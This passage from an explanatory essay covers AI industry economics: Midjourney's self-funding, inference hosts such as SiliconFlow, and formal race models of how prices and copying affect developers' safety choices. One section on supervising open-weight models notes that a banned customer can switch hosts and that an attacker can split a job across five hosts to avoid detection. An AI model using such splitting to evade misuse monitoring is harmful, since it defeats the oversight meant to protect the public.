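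Midjourney's customers have plenty of alternatives. OpenAI, Google, Ideogram and the German company Black Forest Labs all make image generators, and most of them update their models often. Midjourney released V7 ten days after OpenAI released a new image model in March 2025, and V8.2 the day after Black Forest Labs launched Flux.3 in July 2026. With so many releases, some are bound to fall close together by chance. Ten days is also too short to train a model, so a rival's launch could at most have changed the release date.

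There is weak evidence that competition is hurting Midjourney. Contrary Research counted over 21 million members in the company's Discord group in May 2025, and the group had 19.4 million in March 2026. Some users may have moved to Midjourney's website, which became widely available in 2024.

Because Midjourney is independent, a delay of several months is unwelcome but not dangerous. When the delayed V8 arrived, Midjourney's main image model was 11 months old, but the company was still profitable. Anthropic could not wait as easily, because it has large contracts and relies on new models. Under the invented cost split above, Midjourney could lose two-thirds of its revenue and still cover its costs if it paused training and could give up rented chips as customers left.

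Midjourney added video in 2025 and, as Pillay reports, launched a 24-hour stream of generated clips that July. In August 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and a much larger developer, announced that it would license Midjourney's technology for its own models and products. Midjourney can therefore supply a company that feels pressure to race, even though it feels little itself. TBPN Digest's *Midjourney hits $500M ARR with zero outside funding* (2026) credits the deal with helping revenue reach $500 million, but says it is unclear whether Meta pays a fixed sum. Latka dates its $500 million estimate to May 2025, before the announcement, so subscriptions may account for nearly all of it.

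### Bills that subscriptions may not cover

Midjourney has no outside investors, so it has to pay for setbacks such as lawsuits out of sales. Disney and Universal sued it for copyright infringement in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Moon (2026) reports in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that Midjourney wanted the studios to disclose their own use of AI. The studios opposed Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over evidence. Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

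Defending itself against copyright claims requires Midjourney to pay lawyers and takes up the time of its few engineers. Losing would cost far more, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. For 1,000 works, the maximum would be $150 million, or 30% of Midjourney's revenue at the highest estimate. Midjourney might have to skip a model to pay that, while a developer with billions of dollars from investors could pay it and carry on as before.

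Holz's own plans could end the company's independence sooner. AI Magazine reports that he hired Ahmad Abbas, who had worked on Apple's Vision Pro headset, to develop custom chips. Holz has said that producing 50,000 units of the hardware he has in mind would cost $20 billion, which is 40 years of revenue at $500 million a year. The Information suggested in March 2026 that he might have to accept venture capital.

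### A cheaper kind of model

Midjourney entered its market when a founder with some savings could still afford to compete. Holz estimated that developers had trained only about two dozen models of this type by 2022. Most image developers that started later took outside money. Ideogram, for example, raised $16.5 million before its first release in 2023.

Image generators can also keep customers for reasons other than capability. Midjourney deliberately gave its pictures a recognisable style, and someone who likes it may stay even if another model follows instructions more accurately. A programmer who needs working code has much less reason to stay with a weaker model.

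The largest difference is the cost of research. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. Midjourney's entire estimated revenue for 2025 would cover nine days of that spending. A frontier language developer that copied Midjourney's prices, small staff and refusal of investors could still be unable to train its next model.

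## Services that run open models without building frontier ones

An inference host is a company that avoids the cost of frontier research by running open-weight models trained by other developers. It rents or buys chips, loads the published parameters onto them and sells the tokens. Most of these models have licences that allow this free of charge, so the host pays mainly for chip time.

### What SiliconFlow earns and spends

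SiliconFlow, a Beijing host founded in August 2023, applied on 30 June 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong. Wallstreetcn reports that its revenue grew from 7.3 million yuan in 2024 to 55.3 million ($8 million) in 2025, while its gross margin fell from 39.4% to minus 24%, meaning it spent 1.24 yuan on providing its services for every yuan of sales. KrASIA's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute* (2026) also reports that the company sells tokens at a loss.

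The average covers two very different businesses:

| SiliconFlow in 2025 | Revenue (million yuan) | Direct costs (million yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and reserved chips in the cloud | 29.3 | 64.1 | −119% |
| Software installed on customers' own machines | 26.1 | 4.6 | 82.5% |
| Total | 55.3 | 68.6 | −24% |

SiliconFlow makes a good profit when the customer supplies the chips and a heavy loss when it has to supply them itself.

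Even the cloud figure makes the business look better than it is, because it leaves out some computing costs. SiliconFlow gave away vouchers for free tokens, and when the people who used them had never paid for anything, it recorded the computing as a marketing expense, which came to another 54.2 million yuan. With that included, cloud computing and related costs were four times cloud revenue. SiliconFlow processed about 36.7 trillion tokens in 2025, so it took in roughly 0.8 yuan (12 cents) per million tokens and spent 3.2 yuan (47 cents).

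About 716,000 customers bought tokens by the unit that year, spending an average of 20 yuan ($3) each. The five largest customers accounted for 45% of all revenue, down from 85% in 2024, and four of those five bought installed software. The largest, a chip designer, paid 7.5 million yuan, as much as 378,000 average token buyers combined.

SiliconFlow's net loss was 345 million yuan, or 187 million excluding share awards to staff and interest on investors' redemption rights. Its operations used 172 million yuan of cash in 2025, and it ended the year with 272 million in cash and deposits. It raised more than 2 billion yuan in June 2026, according to Caixin Global's *SiliconFlow Raises $294 Million as China's AI Inference Demand Surges* (2026). Its listing was still awaiting approval in the autumn. 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收” 拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股”* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator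 received the paperwork on 19 October.

A second Chinese host, PPLabs, has also applied to list in Hong Kong. It loses money on its cloud business too, though much less. Lee reports in *PPLabs eyes capital refresh as losses linger on heavy investments* that the company's AI cloud revenue rose more than tenfold in 2025 to 119 million yuan, and that its gross margin on that business improved from minus 95.1% to minus 10.7%.

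### One server, 30% busy and 80% busy

Two hosts that run the same open model sell nearly the same product. They can differ in speed and reliability, and some compress the model to save memory, which may make its answers slightly worse. But most hosts accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can switch between them by editing a line or two of settings. If a host charges much more than its costs, another can undercut it. The model's developer usually sells access too, and SiliconFlow considers developers' prices when setting its own, sometimes offering a discount. If the developer runs the model very cheaply, as Liang believes DeepSeek does, the margin between the developer's price and a host's costs is small.

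A host's profit then depends largely on how busy its chips are. Suppose a host rents a server with eight H100 chips at the actual October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, or $21.92 an hour in total. For illustration, assume that the server can process 50 million tokens an hour when fully busy and that the market price is 80 cents per million tokens.

| | Busy 30% of the time | Busy 80% of the time |
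|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold per hour | 15 million | 40 million |
| Revenue per hour | $12.00 | $32.00 |
| Rent per hour | $21.92 | $21.92 |
| Profit or loss per hour | −$9.92 | $10.08 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.46 | $0.55 |
| Gross margin | −83% | 31.5% |

Over a month, the same server loses about $7,200 or makes about $7,400, depending on how busy it is. It breaks even when it is busy 55% of the time. At 25%, its gross margin would be minus 119%, the same as SiliconFlow's cloud business in 2025. The match is a coincidence, since the server's numbers are invented, but Wallstreetcn gives low utilisation as the main cause of SiliconFlow's loss. The company had to rent chips ahead of demand and did not yet have enough customers to keep them busy. KrASIA also mentions a price war, and a host that charges too little can lose money even on a busy server.

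A server bought for $300,000 and used for five years costs $8.85 an hour, including running costs, so its owner makes $3.15 an hour even at 30% utilization. At 80%, the owner's cost falls to 22 cents per million tokens. The owner could then cut the price to 40 cents and keep a gross margin of 45%, while a renter with the same utilization would lose money. The owner risks the chips becoming outdated early, but owning is much more profitable than renting over five years. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference* reports that some investors worry about three American hosts, Baseten, Fireworks AI and Modal, which lease all their capacity and have to keep chips running in case requests arrive.

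Better software gives a host a temporary advantage. If its engineers get 50% more tokens from the rented server, the cost at 80% utilisation falls from 55 cents to 37 cents per million tokens. Once several hosts can do the same, the price can fall far enough below 55 cents that a host with the old software loses money even when its servers are full.

A host can also shift the cost of idle time to its customers or to the owners of the chips it rents. A customer who reserves a server for a fixed fee pays whether or not anyone sends a request. SiliconFlow wants to move some of its rentals to contracts that pay the chips' owner a share of revenue. If the owner took 60%, the host in the example would keep 40% of revenue however busy the server was, and the owner would get only $7.20 an hour from a server that was 30% busy. Few owners would agree to that when they could rent the server out for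 $21.92, but an owner whose chips would otherwise sit idle might. PPLabs relies on partners with idle machines.

### Why a small host struggles

Hosts have a reason to grow even though they don't train frontier models, because a large host can fill its servers more easily than a small one.

Suppose jobs arrive at random and each one occupies a whole server. A small host needs four servers on average, but hourly demand has a standard deviation of about √4 = 2. To cover demand two standard deviations above the average, it must rent eight servers, which are busy 50% of the time. A host that needs 400 on average has a standard deviation of about √400 = 20, so it rents 440 and keeps them busy 91% of the time. At the prices in the example, the small host loses money and the large one has a gross margin of 40%, although they pay the same rent per server and run the same software.

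Real demand is less random than that, because customers in the same country tend to work at the same hours. A large host can look for customers in other time zones. SiliconFlow is trying to do this, but 96% of its 2025 revenue still came from mainland China.

Offering many models makes it harder for a host to use its servers efficiently. SiliconFlow has supported more than 170 models since it started, and a busy server can't instantly switch to another very large model. If a host splits 20 servers evenly among ten popular models, one model may have a queue while another has almost no users. Sparse models such as DeepSeek's also need more simultaneous requests to run efficiently than a small host can get.

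These services also pay for engineering, and making a new model run well on a particular chip takes about the same work whether ten customers use it or ten thousand. SiliconFlow's research and development cost 209 million yuan in 2025, nearly four times its revenue, even though it did no frontier training. About three-quarters of that was for staff, including share awards.

The Chinese market already largely fits this reasoning. According to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, three large suppliers processed 87% of the country's tokens in 2025, and SiliconFlow came fourth with 1.5%. Bamboo Works' *SiliconFlow does AI integration* points out that its larger rivals can also sell storage, databases and security in the same package. A cloud company can afford to make very little on tokens if selling them brings in customers for its other services.

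### The American hosts

Fireworks AI, which former Meta engineers founded in 2022, shows that a host can do much better than SiliconFlow. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* estimates the company's gross margin at about 50% and its annualized revenue at $800 million in May 2026, up from $305 million at the end of 2025. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates a gross margin of about 45% for Together AI, another American host. Neither company publishes accounts, so these figures are much less certain than SiliconFlow's, but Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) also puts annual recurring revenue above $1 billion at both.

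Fireworks and Together AI mostly sell something other than the same tokens as other hosts, so their margins are not good evidence that reselling identical tokens is profitable. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), more than 95% of the tokens Fireworks serves come from custom work, such as open models that a customer has trained further on its own data. To undercut Fireworks, another host would first have to get the customised model and make it run well. Together AI gets only 30–40% of its revenue from selling tokens and most of the rest from renting out chips. SiliconFlow's profitable business is also outside plain token sales.

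These hosts are also under pressure to grow. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) reports that Fireworks raised $1.51 billion in July 2026 at that valuation. By October it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. KrASIA gives SiliconFlow's valuation as 7.7 billion yuan, about 139 times its 2025 revenue. But a host can deliver the growth its investors expect by adding chips and customers, without building a stronger model.

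### Apertus and Public AI

Public money can pay for both the model and the chips that run it. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model Apertus in September 2025. Along with its parameters, they published its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data, which few developers do. The larger of the two versions has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The work took roughly six million chip-hours on Alps, the centre's publicly funded supercomputer. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that would cost about $16 million.

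Public AI, a non-profit project, offers Apertus through a chat website and an API. The service was free at launch and ran on chip time donated by companies and national computing centres. Public AI hoped governments and other institutions would support it in the long run.

Unlike a commercial host, a free service earns nothing from extra users to cover the costs they add. If a regular user goes through 100,000 tokens a day at 55 cents per million, serving that person costs about $1.65 a month. A million such users would cost about $20 million a year, more than the estimated cost of training the model. Donated chips that would otherwise be idle can support a modest number of people very cheaply, but a popular service would need a permanent budget.

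When it came out, Apertus was roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. The 2025 version is far weaker than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models that commercial hosts were selling a year later. It is useful to researchers who want to study the training data and to people who write in languages that commercial developers neglect. A programmer who needs an agent to work on a large codebase would choose a stronger model.

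That weakness limits how much Apertus can speed up or slow down the race. The Swiss team has no investors to repay and loses no sales if it spends another two months on tests. But Apertus takes few customers from the leading developers, so it gives them little reason to change what they do. A government that wanted a public model to compete with the best would have to pay for frontier research, which would add another competitor to the race.

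### Do hosts slow the race or feed it?

A commercial host doesn't need a lead in capability. SiliconFlow spent about 45 million yuan ($6.7 million) on computing for research in 2025, to adapt models, improve its software and test its platform. Anthropic spent that much on computing for future models every three hours in early 2026. If DeepSeek took eight extra weeks to test a model, SiliconFlow could keep selling the old one, and no other host would have the new one either. A host also doesn't need to care much which developer is ahead, because it can usually add a newly published model within a week.

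But hosts need others to keep publishing strong models. If open models fell far behind closed ones, customers would leave. SiliconFlow also warns investors that developers might stop releasing their models' weights. A host therefore benefits when developers of open models race each other, even though it doesn't take part in the race.

Hosts may also encourage those developers, but they leave developers with less to spend on the next model. A developer earns nothing from the tokens that a host sells under a free licence, and competition from hosts limits what the developer can charge for its own tokens.

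In return, the developer reaches more users. SiliconFlow has more than 10 million registered users, and nearly 100 widely used applications include it as a built-in supplier. A new developer can publish a model and have paying businesses use it within days, without owning a data centre to serve them. A developer that is short of chips can leave much of the inference to hosts and keep its own chips for training. Wide use also helps a developer recruit researchers and impress investors.

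For developers funded mainly by investors, wide use of their models probably matters more than the sales they lose to hosts. In early 2026, for example, sales funded very little of DeepSeek's expansion. Some developers have invested in hosts. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, owns 7.42% of SiliconFlow, and Zhipu is also a shareholder, Wallstreetcn reports. They may expect a good return, but they evidently don't regard hosts as a serious threat. On balance, hosts seem more likely to increase the supply of strong open models than to reduce it.

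In China, hosts also add to the supply of usable computing by running models on domestic chips that few customers could previously use. SiliconFlow began selling access to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 on Chinese chips in February 2025, and to Moonshot's Kimi K2 on chips from MetaX, a Chinese designer, in July. If this moves inference off scarce Nvidia chips, developers have more of those left for training.

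### Supervising a model with many hosts

When a developer keeps a model's parameters private, it can decide who runs the model. It can look for signs of misuse in the requests, close an account, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, each host makes these decisions separately. A customer banned by one host can buy access to the same model from another within minutes. An attacker can divide a job among five hosts so that none sees more than a fifth of it.

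Privacy promises make misuse harder to detect. SiliconFlow deletes customers' questions and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them, which businesses with confidential data want. It can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but its staff can't review a suspicious customer's past conversations. When it installs its software on a customer's own machines, it doesn't see the requests.

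Withdrawing a model is harder still. If DeepSeek had gone ahead with its plan to shut down V4-Pro, other hosts could have continued to sell it. That protects customers who have built products on the model. But if researchers found that a published model reliably helped people make a biological weapon, its developer would have to persuade every host to remove it, and could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

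Economies of scale concentrate hosting in a few companies, which makes supervision somewhat easier than the number of hosts suggests. Three suppliers process 87% of China's tokens, so a regulator could cut off most ordinary users there by giving orders to a few companies. Requiring hosts to check their customers and share reports of abuse could also catch abusers who move from one host to another.

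Someone with modest skill and a little money could run an open model without a hosting service. The parameters of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash take up 552 gigabytes if each one is stored in a single byte, so they fit on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of chip memory and rents for about $530 a day. One person would use the server very inefficiently, which would make a hosting service unprofitable but hardly matters to someone who needs the model for a weekend. A developer that publishes its parameters therefore has to find the serious dangers before release, because it can't recall the model later if it cut its safety tests short to keep up with a rival.

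## What a cheap competitor does to the reward for being ahead

Judging the effect of a cheap competitor requires considering both prices and danger, which researchers have mostly studied separately. Safety researchers have used formal models for more than a decade to study how developers trade safety for speed, while economists have studied how prices affect innovation.

### A race without money

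*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

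Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk with five teams drops to 60%.

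Information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, they choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to stay in contention. If everyone knows everything, the chance is 42%. The leader can then see how close the runner-up is, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. If its lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, its safety level falls from 60% to 20%.

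Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to what their opponent had just done. This roughly fits the model, although a game is a weak guide to how a company's board would decide.

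Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, prices and budgets. Their teams cannot buy more capability, and they earn nothing before the race ends. But money can enter the model through e, the enmity between teams. If W is what a team gets from winning, L what it gets when a rival wins, and D what it gets in a disaster, then e = (W − L)/(W − D). A cheap competitor that cuts the profit from winning brings W closer to L, which lowers e and makes the race safer. If the competitor is also trying to win, it raises n, the number of teams, which makes the race more dangerous. A fourth team that joins three others leaves safety unchanged only if it also reduces e by a quarter. A company that only copies and resells lowers e without adding a team.

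### What a leader can charge

Suppose a customer values a follower's model at 10 and a leader's at 14. If the leader is the only seller, it can charge up to 14. If the follower charges 1, the customer gains 10 − 1 = 9 by buying the cheap model, so the leader can charge at most 14 − 9 = 5.

Now compare this with what the leader could charge before it improved its model from 10 to 14:

| | Leader's model worth 10 | Leader's model worth 14 | Gain from improving |
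|---|---|---|---|
| No follower | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Follower charges 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Follower charges 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A cheap rival does not change the leader's reward for each step forward, but it cuts the income the leader could spend on research from 14 to 5, or by 64%.

The example treats all customers as identical. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) uses a more realistic rule, in which a customer's benefit is the model's quality multiplied by a personal taste for quality, minus the price. If tastes range evenly from 0 to 2 and serving customers costs nothing, a leader without a follower earns 7 per potential customer, 2 more than before it improved its model. If a follower charges 1, the leader's best price is 4.50, at which it keeps 56% of the customers and earns about 2.5, again 64% less than without the follower. With the follower, the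 leader gains between 1.6 and 2.1 from improving its model, depending on how the two companies shared the market when their models were equally good. The result therefore roughly holds even when some customers prefer the cheaper model.

A low-price competitor can reduce the leader's reward for a small improvement if the leader's costs are much higher. Suppose each customer costs the leader 2 to serve, and the competitor charges 1 for an equally good model worth 10 to customers. The leader cannot match that price without losing money, so it earns nothing. If it improves its model to be worth 14, it can charge up to 5 and earn 3 per customer, which is less than the 4 in value it added. If each customer costs 5 to serve, even the better model earns no profit, though the leader can still profit from a larger improvement.

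Buyers seem to care a lot about capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. Their estimates imply that a model about a year behind the frontier would need to be four to 50 times cheaper to win the same share of tokens. The range is wide because they could not measure the effect of price precisely. Even the low end suggests that a leader can charge several times as much as a good follower and keep many of its customers.

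A developer's profit also depends on how its customers compete with each other. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses businesses that adapt a developer's model and sell the result. The developer's profit always rises when these businesses compete harder on quality, but it can fall when they compete harder on price, because they then spend less on adapting the model.

### How long a lead lasts

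The leader's total reward also depends on how quickly followers catch up. If the prices in the example are monthly and followers take 12 months to copy an improvement, the improvement earns the leader an extra 4 × 12 = 48 per customer. If they take 4 months, it earns 16. Any improvement that costs between 16 and 48 per customer is then no longer worth making.

But a leader with bills to pay may have to improve its model faster. Suppose it earns 5 a month while it is ahead and 1 a month after competitors catch up. With one improvement a year, it earns 60 a year if each lead lasts 12 months, but only 28 if each lead lasts four. To get back to 60 with four-month leads, it has to improve its model three times a year. A company with no debts could accept the 28 and slow down, but 28 isn't enough for a company that has promised its chip suppliers 50 a year.

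Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from other developers take about four-fifths of the lost share, while price competition accounts for almost none of the loss. To pay for a typical training run, a new frontier model has to reach annualised revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch. Developers can survive weaker launches because they carry much of what they learn into the next model.

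OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than a large company with a long contract, so these figures probably exaggerate how fast a typical business customer leaves. The speed also varies by task. A frontier model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation does not decline. Developers gain little from a stronger model on tasks where older models are good enough.

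A leader can influence how closely a cheap rival copies it. In the model by Sen and colleagues, the follower distils the leader's model, paying the leader's usual price for the outputs it trains on. If the leader's price is high, the follower can attract customers with a mediocre cheap model, so it copies little. If the leader lowers that price, the follower needs better quality to compete, so it copies more. A price cut meant to hurt the follower can therefore bring it closer to the leader in quality. The leader can also distil its own model and sell the smaller version cheaply to compete with the follower directly.

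*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but that companies may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. A low-price company that can copy quickly has a strong reason to wait and let the leader make the expensive mistakes.

### Competition and innovation

Economists have argued for much longer about whether competition encourages innovation. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitor, because its new product replaces one that was already making money. In the pricing example, a monopolist that already sells the model worth 10 gains 4 by improving it to 14. A newcomer that builds the model worth 14, while others sell the older one for 1, goes from earning nothing to earning 5.

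Joseph Schumpeter had stressed the opposite effect, that large profits pay for innovation and give companies a reason to attempt it. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined the two arguments in 2005. They found an inverted U, in which innovation rises as competition increases from a low level and falls once competition becomes very strong.

Their explanation depends on how far apart the companies' models are in quality. Suppose two companies sell equally good models, worth 10 to each of 100 customers, and split the customers evenly. In a relaxed market, each charges 8 and earns 400. If one improves its model to be worth 14 and the other responds by cutting its price to 1, the improved company can charge everyone 5 and earn 500, a gain of 100. In a fierce market, each charges 1 and earns only 50, so the same improvement gains 450. Equally matched companies therefore have more to gain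 from improving their models when price competition is strong.

Fierce competition has the opposite effect on a company that is already behind. Catching up can earn it 400 in the relaxed market but only 50 in the fierce one, which may not cover the cost of the research. Strong competition therefore encourages level companies to pull ahead, then discourages those left behind from following, and the balance between these two effects produces the inverted U.

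Applied to AI, the theory predicts that very cheap models will increase the pressure on leading developers that are close to each other and discourage those well behind them. It does not predict a general slowdown.

### Prices inside a race

Recent race models include some of the economics that Armstrong and colleagues left out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that decide how much computing power to put into research. A catastrophe wipes out all three. If they avoid one, each keeps a business worth B, and the one that wins the market also gets a prize Π. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning, and a 12-month lead multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5.

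A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate and κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier. The last term, π = Π/(Π + NB), is the share of the industry's future value that depends on winning. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three developers, it would be 0.25%, because nobody could gain on the others.

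Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing into research. In the model, they go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25%. These figures are illustrative, and the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

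There are no prices in Gan's model, but the pricing example shows where they would go. A cheap follower takes away income that every leading developer would have earned no matter who was ahead, which lowers B. Faster copying reduces what a developer earns by being ahead, which lowers Π. The two have opposite effects:

| Change | Share of value that depends on winning (π) | Threshold for accepting a month's delay | Computing spent on research |
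|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 8.3% | 50% |
| B falls by half | 67% | 10.8% | 95%, the maximum |
| Π falls to a third | 25% | 4.5% | 8% |

When B falls, developers race harder because they have less to lose in a catastrophe. In the pricing example, Π falls to a third when copying takes four months instead of 12. That drop lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. On this reasoning, DeepSeek does more to slow the race by publishing its models and methods than by selling tokens cheaply, and the low price alone might speed it up.

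Publishing findings slows the race most when every developer does it. Gan shows that if all developers published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But the leading American developers keep their methods private. They can use DeepSeek's findings without giving up their own, so most of the reward for being ahead remains.

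The result also conflicts with the formula s = Δ/e from the older model, in which a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. The effect of a shorter lead depends largely on whether the follower can overtake. If the follower can only copy, a shorter lead makes winning less valuable, as in Gan's model. A shorter lead is dangerous if the follower can use what it copied to get ahead, because the leader then has to worry about losing altogether. DeepSeek is hard to classify because it has mostly followed the frontier but intends to reach it.

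Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a different reason why low profits might help. Two companies in their model can change speed at any time, and the risk of disaster appears when AI gets ahead of safety research. Each company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Starting level with safety research, both do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when the hazard from racing is at least

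(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 4%, the hazard has to be 2%. If competition passes most of the benefit of joint progress to customers and α − β falls to 1%, a hazard of 0.5% is enough. Companies that earn little from advancing together have less reason to take the risk.

Companies could still race, because each gains by moving ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that for a middle range of hazards, both racing and restraint are stable, so a company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for longer. Neither Fudenberg and Koh's model nor Gan's includes the leader's budget. Gan's developers get more computing power however little they earn, and development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

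A smaller budget would slow research but might not make it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few companies, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A leader that loses two-thirds of its income to a cheap rival might cut its safety team first.

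### Will low profits thin the field?

Liang expects low profits to reduce the number of developers. In the leaked transcript, he told investors that China had far too many companies building large models, while the United States had perhaps three. He thought the Chinese companies were drawn by the prospect of high margins, and that some would quit when margins proved ordinary. According to Jiemian News (界面新闻), he expected China to end up with three or four developers, which he considered enough for a price war. He expected the survivors to differ mainly in cost, and then in how many months they were ahead or behind.

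If he is right, the survivors would race less, judging by the race models. In Gan's model with two developers instead of three, 11% of computing goes to research, the transition takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when fewer companies share the same total resources, they shift some of those resources from speed to safety.

But low profits will drive out only the companies that wanted profits. Developers with other motives, or with a profitable parent company, can stay. Three or four Chinese developers and three American ones would still total six or seven, more than in Gan's dangerous case. Liang also wanted consolidation because it would stop China from dividing its chips among too many companies. A survivor with three times as many chips could train a much stronger model.

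DeepSeek also weakens his argument because, although its low price discourages newcomers, its published models and methods make it cheaper to enter the market. The wide margin on its API also gives competitors little reason to think the business is unprofitable.

### Amodei's case that savings go into stronger models

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that greater efficiency does not reduce spending. Suppose a $10 million model can solve 40% of a set of programming tasks and a $100 million model can solve 60%. If a new method halves the cost of training, a developer could solve 40% of the tasks for $5 million. Amodei says the developer will instead spend $10 million or more on a better model, because a smarter model is so valuable. He expected American developers to adopt DeepSeek's innovations and put the savings into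 models costing billions of dollars.

Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips, and he runs a company that depends on demand for stronger models. Still, his reasoning fits the pricing example, where the reward for an improvement stays the same. If improvements also become cheaper to make, a developer should make more of them.

He adds that this spending is "limited only by the company's financial resources", which a cheap rival can reduce. In the pricing example, the leader's income falls from 14 to 5, so it needs methods that are 2.8 times as efficient (14/5) to do as much research as before. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, the leader would make up for the lost income in about nine months, or sooner if the cheap rival published useful methods.

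A developer that lives on its sales, as Midjourney does, has to cut research when its income falls. A developer that raises money can keep spending if investors believe the next model will earn enough, and a cheap follower leaves much of those earnings intact. Investors might still lose confidence if followers kept catching up before each model had paid for itself.

### When profit hardly matters

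Some developers would race even if the commercial reward disappeared. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's consumer and business products were by-products of its work on artificial general intelligence. A price war could stop such a founder's work by exhausting the budget, but reducing the profit from success would do very little to discourage it.

A company may also keep racing because staying out would not protect it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies sometimes race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

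Governments have their own reasons to want to be ahead. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, people could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In the terms of the older race model, these officials put e close to 1 or even above it, and the price of tokens doesn't change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think others haven't adopted them. A government that sees AI as a race can also replace the income a developer loses to a cheap rival.

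The largest reward may come from using AI to do AI research. Amodei argued that a temporary lead could become durable if AI systems help build better ones. In Gan's scenario, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the transition as at the beginning. A four-month lead would then represent as much progress as 40 months of work did at the beginning, so the leader's advantage would grow even if the follower stayed four months behind.

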